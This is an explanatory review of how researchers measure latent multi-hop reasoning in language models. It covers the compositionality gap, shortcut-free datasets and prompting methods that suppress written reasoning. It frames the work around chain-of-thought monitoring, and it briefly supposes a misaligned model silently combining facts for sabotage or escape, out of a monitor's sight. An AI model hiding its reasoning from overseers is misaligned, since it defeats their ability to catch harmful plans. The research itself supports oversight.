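# How prompt structure and relations affect multi-hop reasoning in large language models

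## What it means to combine facts without writing the steps

Completing the sentence "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" requires two facts, that Stevie Wonder sings "Superstition" and that his mother is Lula. A large language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict how text continues, may have learned both. Researchers want to know whether it can combine them internally and continue immediately with "Lula", or whether it first has to write out that the singer is Stevie Wonder. They call combining facts without writing the steps latent multi-hop reasoning. A hop is one step from an entity to another through a relation, such as from a song to its singer.

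The example comes from Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, and so does the notation. They write a fact as an entity, a relation and a second entity, and they treat the relation as a function that returns one entity for each entity it receives. Let e1 be "Superstition", r1 the relation *singer*, e2 Stevie Wonder, r2 the relation *mother* and e3 Lula. Then:

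r1(e1) = e2

r2(e2) = e3

r2(r1(e1)) = e3

The functions work from the inside out, so the model needs the singer first, although "mother" comes first in the sentence. The head entity, e1, is the one named in the question. The bridge entity, e2, links the two facts and is never named, only described by the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'", which is called the bridge description. *Singer* and *mother* form the relation pair. "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" is a single-hop question because it needs only one fact, while the longer sentence is a two-hop question. Both terms cover unfinished sentences as well as ordinary questions. The function notation is less suited to relations like *sibling*, which often have neither a single answer nor a best-known one. Yang and colleagues use only facts that have one or the other.

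Whether models can combine facts without writing the steps affects how well people can supervise AI systems by reading their output. Many models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, call this text a valuable tool for oversight at present, but warn that some changes of architecture could weaken it. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, argue that if models could not combine even two facts without writing, the far longer reasoning behind a seriously harmful act would probably have to appear in the text too, where a monitor could catch it. If models can combine facts without writing the steps, that reassurance is weaker. Balesni and colleagues add that question answering is a crude proxy, and that testing monitors on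 realistic tasks would tell us more. How models combine facts also affects whether engineers can correct what a model has stored. Suppose a company gets a new chief executive and an engineer edits that one fact in the model. A model that works out "the birthplace of the company's chief executive" from its parts will now give the new person's birthplace, but a model that stored the old birthplace as a separate fact will still give the old one. Yang and colleagues point out that editing the base facts can never be enough in the second case.

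### One pass through the network

Most large language models today are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors go through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each layer adds something to them. Attention brings in information from the same and earlier positions in the text. A feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Researchers have compared this block to a memory that returns stored content when the input matches a pattern.

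The vector that the model holds for one token after one layer is a hidden state. After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state of the final token, x, by a matrix W, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probabilities for the next token = softmax(xW)

A forward pass is one run through all of the model's layers, and it produces one token. The model then adds that token to the text and runs another pass to produce the next one.

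In the "Superstition" sentence, the hidden states at "mother" contain nothing about the song, because attention reaches only backwards. The model can identify Stevie Wonder no earlier than the end of the title, and it needs his mother's name by the time it has processed "is". Information also moves only from earlier layers to later ones within a pass, so Balesni and colleagues conclude that the first lookup has to happen in an earlier layer than the second. If the model identified the singer in layer 20 but the fact about his mother was stored in layer 10, the bridge entity would be available too late for the second lookup.

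Writing the intermediate answer gets around this, because once "Stevie Wonder" is in the text, the next pass can use the name from the first layer on. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) build their argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* on this point. In a standard transformer, the chain of thought is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through it. They also calculate that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, can perform at most 11,662 elementary operations in sequence between one token and the next. That limit restricts very long silent reasoning but does not rule out two lookups, and experiments are needed to show whether trained models manage them.

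### Three tasks that share one question

The label "multi-hop reasoning" covers at least three tasks, and the same question can serve for all of them.

In latent reasoning from memory, the model receives a prompt such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" without the facts needed to complete it. It has to recall who the singer is and who the singer's mother is, and begin its response with the answer.

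In the second task, the prompt supplies the facts. It states that Stevie Wonder sings "Superstition" and that Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula, then gives the same unfinished sentence. The model now needs to find and connect the supplied statements, which it could do just as well if the song and singer were invented. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) calls this the open-book form, and calls the form in which all the facts come from memory closed-book. Open-book tests often include distractors, which are texts that look relevant but lack the needed information, and they generally don't limit how much the model may reason before answering.

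In the third task, the model reasons in written steps. It writes that the singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder, then that Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula, and then gives the answer. Each sentence may need only one lookup.

An experimenter chooses separately where the facts come from and whether the model may write before it answers. If the facts are in the prompt, for example, the model can write out steps or combine the facts without writing any.

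A model's result on one of these tasks is a poor guide to its results on the others. Balesni and colleagues showed this with invented facts, which no model could have seen before. They fine-tuned four models on statements such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. All four then did well on the single-hop questions, and they could say where Russ's spouse was born if they were allowed to work step by step. They did no better than chance when they had to name the city without writing any steps. Models could combine the two facts without written steps when both were in the same prompt, but success on this open-book version doesn't show that a model can combine facts from memory.

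### Where a right answer can come from

A model that immediately gives the correct answer may still not have combined any facts. For example, it could complete the easy prompt "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is" with "Paris" either by identifying the country and then its capital, or by associating the tower directly with Paris.

- The model may combine two facts. It gets from the Eiffel Tower to France, the bridge entity, and from France to Paris.
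- It may have memorized an association between the head entity and the answer. "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" occur together in a vast number of texts, and a model can go from one to the other with France playing no part.
- It may guess from the relation alone. The sentence asks for a capital, and a model that always offered a famous capital would be right some of the time. It could ignore the Eiffel Tower altogether.
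- It may have written the steps after all. The text "The Eiffel Tower is in France" can appear in the reply, where anyone can see it, or in a stretch of reasoning that the service does not pass on to the user.

Only the first route is latent reasoning. The association and the guess are shortcuts that can reach the right answer without combining the facts. The last route does combine the facts, but in written steps.

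Hidden reasoning makes it harder to test whether a model can combine facts without writing the steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt wanted immediate answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, whose reasoning users cannot switch off. Greenblatt therefore started the model's reply for it and marked as wrong any response that came back with reasoning. Greenblatt still allows for a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned and the service did not return the reasoning.

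Some questions that look like two-hop questions can behave more like single-hop ones. "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" has Andrew Johnson as its bridge entity, but texts introduce presidents this way so often that, in Greenblatt's view, a model can treat "17th US president" as practically another name for Johnson. The number of hops a model needs can therefore differ from the number a question appears to have, depending on the model's training data.

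Both combination and direct association seem to occur in practice. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for traces of the intermediate answer in the hidden states of Llama 3 3B, a small open model from Meta. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's antonym, the English antonym showed up clearly. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director, even in cases where the year was right. Failing to find a trace is weaker evidence than finding one, because their method can read only part of what a hidden state contains. Still, the model appears to handle the two tasks differently even though they have the same form.

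Yang and colleagues expect a model's prediction to draw on several pathways at once, some of which may only match words that often occur together. A score doesn't show which pathways the model used. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of benchmarks in general, arguing that a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a correct answer reflects memorized knowledge or reasoning.

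### The compositionality gap

Wrong answers need sorting too. A model that has never picked up who sings "Superstition" will miss the two-hop question, but that says nothing about its ability to combine facts. The compositionality gap deals with this by counting only the cases where the model has both parts. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those where it answers both single-hop questions correctly:

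gap = (both single-hop answers right, two-hop answer wrong) / (both single-hop answers right)

Say a tester has 1,000 two-hop questions, and a model answers both underlying single-hop questions correctly for 600 of them. Of these 600 it gets 390 two-hop questions right and 210 wrong. The gap is 210/600, or 35 percent. Perhaps the model also gets 20 two-hop questions right among the 400 where it missed a single-hop question. Its plain accuracy is then 410 out of 1,000, or 41 percent. (Those extra 20 deserve suspicion, because the model reached the answer without showing that it had both facts.)

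A larger model might know both facts for 800 of the questions and answer 520 of those correctly, plus the same 20 others. Its accuracy is higher, at 54 percent, because it knows more facts. The gap is still 280/800, or 35 percent, so it is no better at combining them.

Press and colleagues (2022) reported this pattern in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, which introduced the measure. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, though models could answer some of these questions through shortcuts. The models often failed to combine facts they could state individually. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the finding as a considerable gap that does not decrease as models grow. The finding suggested that size alone would not fix the problem.

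That result is now out of date. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap again on newer models and found that it does shrink with size, from 72 percent in the smallest Llama 3 model they tested to 39 percent in the largest. The improvement tailed off, with no gain between the version with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the one with 405 billion. However, their test differed from the old one. Two of the four tasks behind these figures were arithmetic and the translation of antonyms, and the prompts never named the relations, so the model had to infer them from ten examples. The different trend may therefore be partly due to the questions as well as the models. More recent models have improved further, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of the two-hop questions in Greenblatt's test without written steps.

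Shortcuts can make the gap look too small, because a right answer reached by association counts as a successful combination. Unstable knowledge can make it look too large, because a model may answer a single-hop question correctly once and then fail when the question is reworded. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) address the second problem in *Composition Collapse*. In a test built on dates and the order of events, they counted a fact as known only if the model gave it correctly across several paraphrases. This stricter rule excluded 15 to 44 percent of the cases that the usual check would have accepted, but without it the overall failure rate was only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher, depending on the model. Unstable knowledge therefore explained only part of the measured failure in these fairly small models.

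## Choosing questions that a shortcut cannot answer

Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984, the year Los Angeles hosted the Summer Olympics. A model with both facts can complete "In the year Scarlett Johansson was born, the Summer Olympics were hosted in" with "the United States", using 1984 as the bridge entity. It can also reach that answer without the year, because Johansson is American, so many texts mention her and the United States together, and because no country has hosted the Summer Games more often.

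Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use this example to explain why ordinary two-hop questions make a poor test. They built an alternative called SOCRATES (short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning"), with 7,232 questions chosen so that neither association nor guessing should be enough to answer them.

### How much of the question does the model need?

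A two-hop question consists of a head entity and two relations. A model that combines the facts needs all three parts, so one way to look for shortcuts is to delete a part and check whether the model still gives the same answer. The shortened question is called an ablated prompt. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.

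| Deleted part | Ablated prompt | What "Yoko Ono" would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Head entity | "The spouse of the performer is" | The model offers a famous performer's spouse |
| First relation | "The spouse of Imagine is" | The model associates the song with Yoko Ono |
| Head entity and first relation | "The spouse is" | Yoko Ono is the model's default answer for a spouse |

Biran and colleagues ran the prompts in the top two rows on each model and dropped every question that the model still answered correctly. This removed 10 to 14 percent of the 82,020 questions, leaving between 70,334 and 74,056, depending on the model. Shortcuts may have made up a much larger share of the correct answers, because the 82,020 questions include those that the model would have missed anyway.

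Excluding questions that a model answers correctly without the first relation can also remove some that it answers by combining two facts. "The spouse of Imagine is" makes no literal sense, and a model might complete it by identifying the song's performer and then recalling his wife.

The wording of some questions contains the answer. If the head entity is the University of Warsaw and the answer is Warsaw, the model can copy the answer from the name. Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed cases where such partial matches could help.

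### Building SOCRATES

The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as an entity, a relation and a second entity. Yang, Kassner and colleagues looked for pairs of facts that share an entity. The year 1984 is the second entity in the fact about Johansson's birth and the first in the fact about the Olympic host, so the two facts form a chain.

They then excluded chains with a bridge entity or an answer that is easy to guess. When a person's name suggests their country of birth, the model can guess the bridge entity, which leaves a single-hop question. When one answer is much more common than the others, as the United States might be for company headquarters, the model can guess it without any lookup.

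Templates turned the remaining chains into text. Each relation has its own wording, and the wording for the first relation fits inside the wording for the second to form an unfinished sentence that the answer completes. In the Olympics example, the original sentence ends with "the country of", which indicates that the answer should be a country, not a city. Without that cue, a model could combine the facts correctly but answer "Los Angeles" and be marked wrong.

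The last step was to search for texts that mention the head entity and the answer together. Most developers do not publish their training data, so the researchers used several public collections of pretraining text, totaling 4.8 billion documents, as a proxy. They searched for every combination of the two entities' known names and removed a question if even one document contained both. For some questions, they also checked Google Search. The 7,232 questions are those that remained.

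A search on this scale needs special software. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) introduced the tool used for these counts, a platform of the same name that counts and retrieves text across terabytes of documents.

The corpus search addresses a problem that ablated prompts do not. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) object that Biran's filters do not account for the two facts appearing together in training, where a model could memorize them jointly. A document that states both facts by name contains the head entity and the answer, so the SOCRATES search would find it. When Karmim and colleagues trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, the best GPT-2 version correctly answered 76 percent of two-hop questions about people whose facts had also appeared in combined form, but only 1 percent about people whose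 facts had appeared only singly.

### Checking the answers of each model

The search removes the same questions for every model. Guessing has to be checked separately for each model, because one model's default answer for a capital city may be Paris and another's London.

The model first answers the two single-hop questions. If it misses either one, researchers exclude it for that chain, as they do when measuring the compositionality gap. Otherwise, it receives the ablated prompts. Biran and colleagues removed the head entity and the first relation one at a time, whereas Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed both together in SOCRATES. The SOCRATES prompt therefore detects guesses from the second relation but not an association between the head entity and the answer, which the corpus search is meant to rule out.

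They also discarded replies that state the bridge entity, such as "1984 host, the United States", because the model has then written the intermediate step. Balesni and colleagues applied a similar rule to their open models, checking that replies with the right answer did not also contain the intermediate answer. Greenblatt instead counted a reply as wrong if anything but a stock phrase such as "answer:" came before the answer. This rule is simpler, but it lowers the score of a wordy model that might have answered correctly without the extra words.

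### Latent composability

The score that remains after these checks is latent composability. Call a case usable if the model knows both facts, cannot produce the answer from an ablated prompt and does not state the bridge entity. Then:

latent composability = (usable cases with a correct two-hop answer) / (all usable cases)

Suppose a model knows both facts for 600 questions and answers 114 of the two-hop questions correctly. The naive score is 114/600, or 19 percent, which corresponds to a compositionality gap of 81 percent. Of the 114 right answers, the model can guess 40 from an ablated prompt, and another 20 state the bridge entity. Taking out these 60 cases leaves 54 right answers among 540 usable cases:

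(114 − 40 − 20) / (600 − 40 − 20) = 54/540 = 10 percent

The example assumes that all the unusable cases were among the right answers. If the bridge entity had also appeared in some wrong answers, those answers would have to be subtracted from the 600 too.

The 60 cases are excluded from both the numerator and the denominator because nobody knows how the model would have done on them without the shortcut. Counting them as failures would make little difference here, giving 54/600, or 9 percent, instead of 54/540, or 10 percent. The difference would be larger if the model could guess 300 of the 600 answers. With 54 right answers among the other 300, its latent composability would be 18 percent, but counting the guessable questions as failures would reduce that to 9 percent.

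### Comparing models on the same questions

Comparing scores between models is risky because each model ends up with its own set of usable cases, and difficulty varies widely across SOCRATES. The best models score above 80 percent when the bridge entity is a country but about 5 percent when it is a year.

Two models could be equally good at combining facts, each correctly answering 80 percent of country questions and 5 percent of year questions when it has learned both facts. If the smaller model has learned both facts for 100 questions of each type, it answers 80 and 5 of them correctly, or 85 out of 200 (42.5 percent). If the larger model has learned both facts for the same 100 country questions but for 900 year questions, it answers 80 and 45 correctly, or 125 out of 1,000 (12.5 percent). The larger model looks much worse only because it has learned more dates.

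The remedy is to score both models only on the questions that are usable for both. If this shared set has 100 questions of each type, both models get 42.5 percent. The drawback is that every weak model in the comparison shrinks the set for all the others, and small sets give noisy scores. The margin of error for a score of 10 percent is about 2.5 points either way with 540 questions, but nearly 8 points with 60.

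Published comparisons do not always score models on the same questions. Balesni and colleagues tested 19 models on questions from Biran's dataset and scored each model only on questions for which it could recall both facts. Part of the difference between two models' scores may therefore come from differences in the questions.

### What filtering changes

Many questions in Compositional Celebrities, the set that Press and colleagues used to introduce the compositionality gap, may be answerable through a shortcut. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes the questions as asking for an attribute of a celebrity's birthplace, with 117 countries as intermediate answers. Yang, Kassner and colleagues searched for the celebrity and the answer in Dolma, a large public collection of pretraining text, and found them together for 85.3 percent of the questions. For example, an article about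 a French actor will probably mention Paris whether or not it discusses the capital of France.

Other question sets have the same problem to varying degrees. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (2024) reports how often the head entity and answer of 3,000 chains, each two to four hops long, appear together in Wikipedia and a sample of Dolma. Some pairs appeared together often, while others, such as the musician Jerry Rivers and Donald Trump, rarely did.

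Finding two names in one document shows that the model could have taken a shortcut, but not that it did. Differences in scores are stronger evidence. When Yang, Kassner and colleagues ran their test on a version of the data without protections against shortcuts, scores were about three times higher, so a model that scored 30 percent on that version might score only about 10 percent with the protections in place.

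Shortcuts may not account for all of that difference. The questions that a corpus search removes tend to involve well-documented people and places, because these appear alongside many others in the corpus. Models may also recall facts about them more reliably and combine those facts more easily. If so, the filter removes some correct answers reached by real reasoning along with those reached by shortcuts, and the factor of three overstates the effect of shortcuts.

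### Watching the order in which a model learns

Researchers can use a fully open model to investigate when the two-hop answer first appeared. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is suitable because its developers released its training data, Dolma, and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Yang, Kassner and colleagues asked successive checkpoints the single-hop and two-hop questions. For 12 questions, the model began to give the right two-hop answer after it had learned both single facts.

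We would expect this order from a model that combines facts. A model that had memorized a direct association between the head entity and the answer would not need to learn the single facts first, so its two-hop answer could appear at any time.

Still, 12 questions are very few, and the order alone doesn't rule out separate memorization. Texts state single facts far more often than combined ones, so a model might well learn the single facts earlier even if it later memorized the combined answer separately. The 12 cases are persuasive because the timing and the search for head entity and answer together make separate memorization less likely.

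### Chaining facts that have nothing to do with each other

In January 2026 Ryan Greenblatt published a dataset designed to avoid shortcuts. For example, a model might be asked for the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, which makes the integer 86 the bridge entity. Hardly anyone has a reason to write about Tesla and radon together, so the model will struggle to find a direct association between them.

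Most of the questions start with a fact whose value is a whole number: an element's atomic number, a person's age at death, the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives or in its own lower house, or a piece of trivia. A template then uses that number to pick out something else, such as the element with that atomic number, the state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus the number. For example, technetium has atomic number 43, so the answer to one question is the winner of the 1943 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Other templates go from a state to its motto, flower or number of counties, and from an award winner to a date of birth.

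Greenblatt designed the questions to limit guessing and ambiguity. Each template has enough possible answers that always giving the most common one should score below 5 percent, and the same limit applies to the intermediate values. Award questions use only years with a single winner. No question uses the same type of template twice, which rules out asking for the element whose atomic number is the atomic number of oxygen. As evidence for the guessing limit, Greenblatt notes that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model that is presumably a decent guesser, did very badly on the two-hop questions.

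There is also evidence that the dataset's questions are answerable. Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger Anthropic model, got 99.7 percent of the single-hop questions right, and 96.8 percent of the full questions when it could reason in writing. If it does much worse when it answers immediately, the cause must be the lack of written steps. This is harder to conclude for weaker models. Greenblatt reports accuracy over all questions, not latent composability, so a low score may partly reflect facts that the model never learned.

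The protection is uneven across templates because some of the two-hop questions chain related facts. One asks for the motto of the 35th state to join the union, West Virginia. An encyclopedia article about West Virginia is likely to give both its place in the order and its motto, so a model could have learned to connect the two directly. SOCRATES would discard a question like that if the search turned up such an article.

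Scores on the dataset also depend heavily on which facts it includes. Greenblatt made an easier version that kept only the templates for states by order of joining and elements by atomic number, which Greenblatt expected models to recall more easily. Claude Opus 4's score rose from 31 to 52 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60 to 53, reducing Gemini's lead from 29 points to one. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, but notes that the examples in the prompt also changed, which may have affected the result.

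The rise for Opus 4 suggests that at least some models combine familiar facts more successfully than obscure ones, even when the head entity and the answer are unrelated. For SOCRATES, this supports the suspicion that a filter favoring obscure facts will make such models look less capable than they are.

### What the filters miss and what they throw away

Searching a corpus for an entity's name can miss relevant passages and return irrelevant ones. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) gives the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team. A search for the full name misses texts that only call them "the Bills", "Buffalo" or "the team", but adding "Buffalo" to the search brings in texts about the city. Gottesman and colleagues labeled each mention in the English Wikipedia with the entity it refers to, then compared searches by label with searches by name. As the searches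 returned more passages, the share that were correct stayed above 97 percent with labels but fell as low as 27 percent with names.

For SOCRATES, a false match removes a fair question. A missed mention is more worrying, because it keeps a question that should have been removed and can inflate the score. *LMEnt* also found that models learned facts better from texts that named the entities explicitly. The indirect mentions that a search misses are therefore probably weaker sources of association, which makes missing them a little less worrying.

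Counting by document introduces a smaller error. Models train on passages of limited length, so two names at opposite ends of a long document may never appear in the same training passage. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) compares document counts from *What's In My Big Data?* with counts from the batches of text used in training. The two have a correlation of 0.99, and the document counts run slightly high. This makes the filter a little too strict, which is safer than making it too lenient.

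The choice of corpus is a bigger problem. Researchers can search OLMo's training text, but for a closed model they have to assume that public collections resemble the developer's private data. Balesni and colleagues consider filtering at this scale too difficult to support strong conclusions about memorization. The assumption also weakens with time, because a model trained in 2026 has seen text written after the SOCRATES search, possibly including discussions of the questions themselves. Greenblatt's questions come from a program that can generate new ones. For a related dataset, Greenblatt left the finished questions out of the public code and asked readers not to post them.

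Using invented facts would rule out co-occurrence as a shortcut, but models handle such facts so differently from those learned in pretraining that the results would be hard to interpret.

Strict filters also discard questions on which the model did combine the facts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a path through Texas and a direct path from Dallas to Austin, both active in the same answer. When they replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the path through the state influenced the answer. A filter based on corpus searches would discard this question because Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents.

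The questions that remain are a narrow and unusual selection. SOCRATES covers few relation pairs, because most relations in Wikidata connect things that people write about together. A result on years and countries may not carry over to employers and medical conditions, for example. Greenblatt's templates are not very diverse either, as Greenblatt acknowledges. Many of them also require a simple addition, such as 1900 plus 43, which is unrelated to recalling facts.

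A question such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death is artificial. This makes a right answer convincing evidence of multi-hop reasoning, but it also makes the test less like the situations that concern people who monitor AI systems. Greenblatt expects that the facts a misaligned model would need for sabotage or escape would be much more closely associated than the hops in the dataset. If that is right, a model could do badly on questions without shortcuts and still connect the facts that matter in practice.

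## Asking for an immediate answer: wording, examples, repetition and filler text

Even a question without shortcuts tests latent reasoning only if the model answers immediately. Chat models tend to write an explanation first, so testers have to prevent this, and the method they use can change the score. So can the wording of the question, the examples before it and even meaningless text after it. In Greenblatt's tests, inserting the numbers from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer raised Claude Opus 4's two-hop score from 17 to 31 percent.

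### Keeping the model from writing steps

The simplest way to get an immediate answer is to instruct the model to give one. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for a single line with the answer and no explanations, equations or restatements. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) told two OpenAI models to "emit the final answer on your very first token".

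Models sometimes write out their reasoning despite their instructions. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to count before answering arithmetic problems. About 60 percent of Opus 4.5's replies and 90 percent of Opus 4.6's contained written reasoning. Discarding these replies inflates the score, because models write steps more often on hard problems, so the remaining problems are easier. Opus 4.5 scored 67 percent when these replies were excluded, but 57 or 58 percent in set-ups where it almost never wrote steps.

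Counting replies that contain steps as wrong understates how accurately a model answers immediately, while discarding them can overstate it. Suppose a model that always answered immediately would get 40 of 50 easy questions and 10 of 50 hard ones right, or 50 percent overall. If it instead writes steps on 10 easy and 40 hard questions, about 34 of the 50 replies without steps are right (32 easy, 2 hard). Discarding the other replies gives 34/50, or 68 percent, while counting them as wrong gives 34/100, or 34 percent. A tester can report both figures, along with the share of replies that contained steps.

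The cloze form, an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, leaves less room for an explanation, but the model can complete the sentence grammatically without giving an answer. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) reports a fine-tuned model that completed a sentence about a country's head of government with "also a citizen of New Zealand". Testers often also limit the length of the reply. Shi allowed 10 tokens, which was too few for models trained with a method that made them put a description before each name. One of these models scored 25 percent under that limit and 36 percent when Shi allowed 64 tokens and scored the first sentence. Ten tokens can also be enough to name a short bridge entity before the answer, so a limit doesn't guarantee that the model wrote no intermediate steps.

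A stronger method is prefilling, where the tester writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "Answer:", and the model continues from there. In Baherwani and colleagues' arithmetic test, this cut Opus 4.5's rate of written reasoning to below 1 percent. Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, normally reasons in a separate block before it replies. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) prefilled this block as empty, so the model started directly on its reply.

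Some services don't accept a prefilled reply, so Baherwani and colleagues could not use one with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. For such models, Greenblatt (2025) put "Answer:" at the end of the user's message in an earlier study of mathematics problems, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, but a model can ignore this hint. This difference in prompting can distort comparisons between models. Counting to 100 appeared to raise Opus 4.6's arithmetic score from 62 to 92 percent, but Baherwani and colleagues marked the result as possibly affected by discarded replies. Opus 4.5, which they could prefill, gained 11 points.

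Testers can also check how many reasoning tokens the service reports. Subramani collected 540 replies each from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the reported count was zero every time. Astra also failed some of the hardest questions, which Subramani takes as further evidence that it was not reasoning in hidden text. However, the count comes from the provider, and two models that both use zero reasoning tokens may still do different amounts of computation. Astra has a looped architecture, which reuses layers within a pass, and Subramani suspects that this gives it several chances to retrieve a fact.

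Users cannot switch off reasoning in Gemini 3 Pro, so Greenblatt combined several of these methods. Greenblatt prefilled the reply, rejected any response that returned reasoning, and capped replies at 20 tokens, which would leave little room for reasoning that the service failed to return. Greenblatt also put twenty worked examples before each question, and these greatly reduced how often the model reasoned. Raising the cap made little difference, and Gemini stayed near chance on questions that are very hard without written steps. Greenblatt estimates a little under a 10 percent chance that unreturned reasoning made the scores significantly too high.

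The workaround can also make scores too low, because a prefilled reply is unusual for a model trained to reason first. On arithmetic, counting to 100 lowered Gemini's score from 53 to 32 percent, while ten copies of the problem raised it to 68. Counting seems unlikely to have made the model so much worse at arithmetic. More replies may have included reasoning and been marked wrong, a problem Greenblatt describes for some settings of the two-hop test.

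### The same question in different words

A tester who has prevented written steps still has to choose a wording. The question about Stevie Wonder's mother could take any of these forms:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Nested cloze | The mother of the singer of "Superstition" is |
| Nested question | Who is the mother of the singer of "Superstition"? |
| Nested question with brackets | Who is the mother of (the singer of "Superstition")? |
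| Two sentences | Consider the singer of "Superstition". Who is his mother? |

Shi compared cloze and question forms on 213 two-hop questions from MQuAKE, a dataset for testing whether edited facts carry over to multi-hop questions. Before any editing, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered 51 percent correctly in cloze form, 40 percent in question form, and 54 percent in at least one of the two. It answered about 30 correctly only in cloze form and about six only in question form, a difference too large to be chance.

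The cloze may have done better because it resembles the sentences from which the model learned its facts. But the prompts differed in more than grammar, since Shi put "Answer:" before the cloze and "Answer: The answer is" after the question. The result may also depend on the model. Llama-3-8B scored 43 percent on the cloze and 51 percent when a correct answer to either form counted, so the question form added eight points, compared with three for Qwen2.5-7B.

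The scoring rule affected scores more than the wording did. Shi's usual rule accepts the right name anywhere in the short output. A stricter rule requires the name in the first clause and rejects outputs that name the bridge entity, among other things. Using it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 54 to 35 percent. Like the SOCRATES rule on replies that state the bridge entity, the stricter rule keeps written steps from counting as latent reasoning.

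Even rewording the bridge description can affect accuracy. Shi tested the unedited model on other questions for which it knew both facts, with four worked examples before each question. It scored 67 percent when the bridge description was a phrase like "the country of citizenship of X" or "X's country of citizenship", and 75 percent with the vaguer "associated with X". The difference is about 16 of 203 questions, so chance could explain some of it.

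Splitting a question into two sentences should help more, because the model can identify the singer by the end of the first sentence and use that result while processing every later word. Shi used a two-sentence question from Balesni's benchmark that asks the model to consider the bridge where a fictional person works, then asks which city the bridge is in. Shi kept the benchmark's wording, so the scores don't measure how much the split helps. A fair comparison would also need prompts of equal length, because the extra tokens in the two-sentence version can raise scores by themselves.

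Other recent tests suggest that the effect of rewording is hard to predict. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) used 300 questions of three or six hops and varied the language of the prompt and the number of examples. When the prompts asked for a direct answer, the average score of two Western models stayed between 56 and 60 percent. Adding an example raised the average by two points in Chinese and lowered it by four in English. With only 300 questions, changes this small could be noise.

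*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested two kinds of paraphrase on four-hop questions, but its models could reason before answering. Light paraphrases swapped stock phrases, such as "At what time was" for "When was". Deep paraphrases reworded the whole question but kept its meaning and hops. The paper suggests that the light swaps may have obscured the questions or removed cues the models relied on. Testers therefore can't assume that a small edit is harmless.

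Yu and colleagues checked knowledge across several paraphrases and found that rewording can also affect answers to single-hop questions. If a new wording lowers a two-hop score, the model may have failed to recall one of the facts rather than failed to combine them. The tester can check this by using the same wording in the single-hop questions.

### What worked examples do

Many tests put examples before the question, each a similar question with its immediate answer. The examples show the model the expected format and make it less likely to explain its answer. Greenblatt normally uses ten. Shi added four because the unedited model often wrote out its reasoning, while the fine-tuned versions in the comparison gave short answers.

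Without examples, a model may score low mainly because it fails to follow the format. Baherwani and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3.5-397B on four-digit multiplication. It scored 0 percent with no examples and 90.6 percent with ten, so it could clearly multiply. The same model reached 99.3 percent through an outside provider, so how a model is hosted can also affect the baseline.

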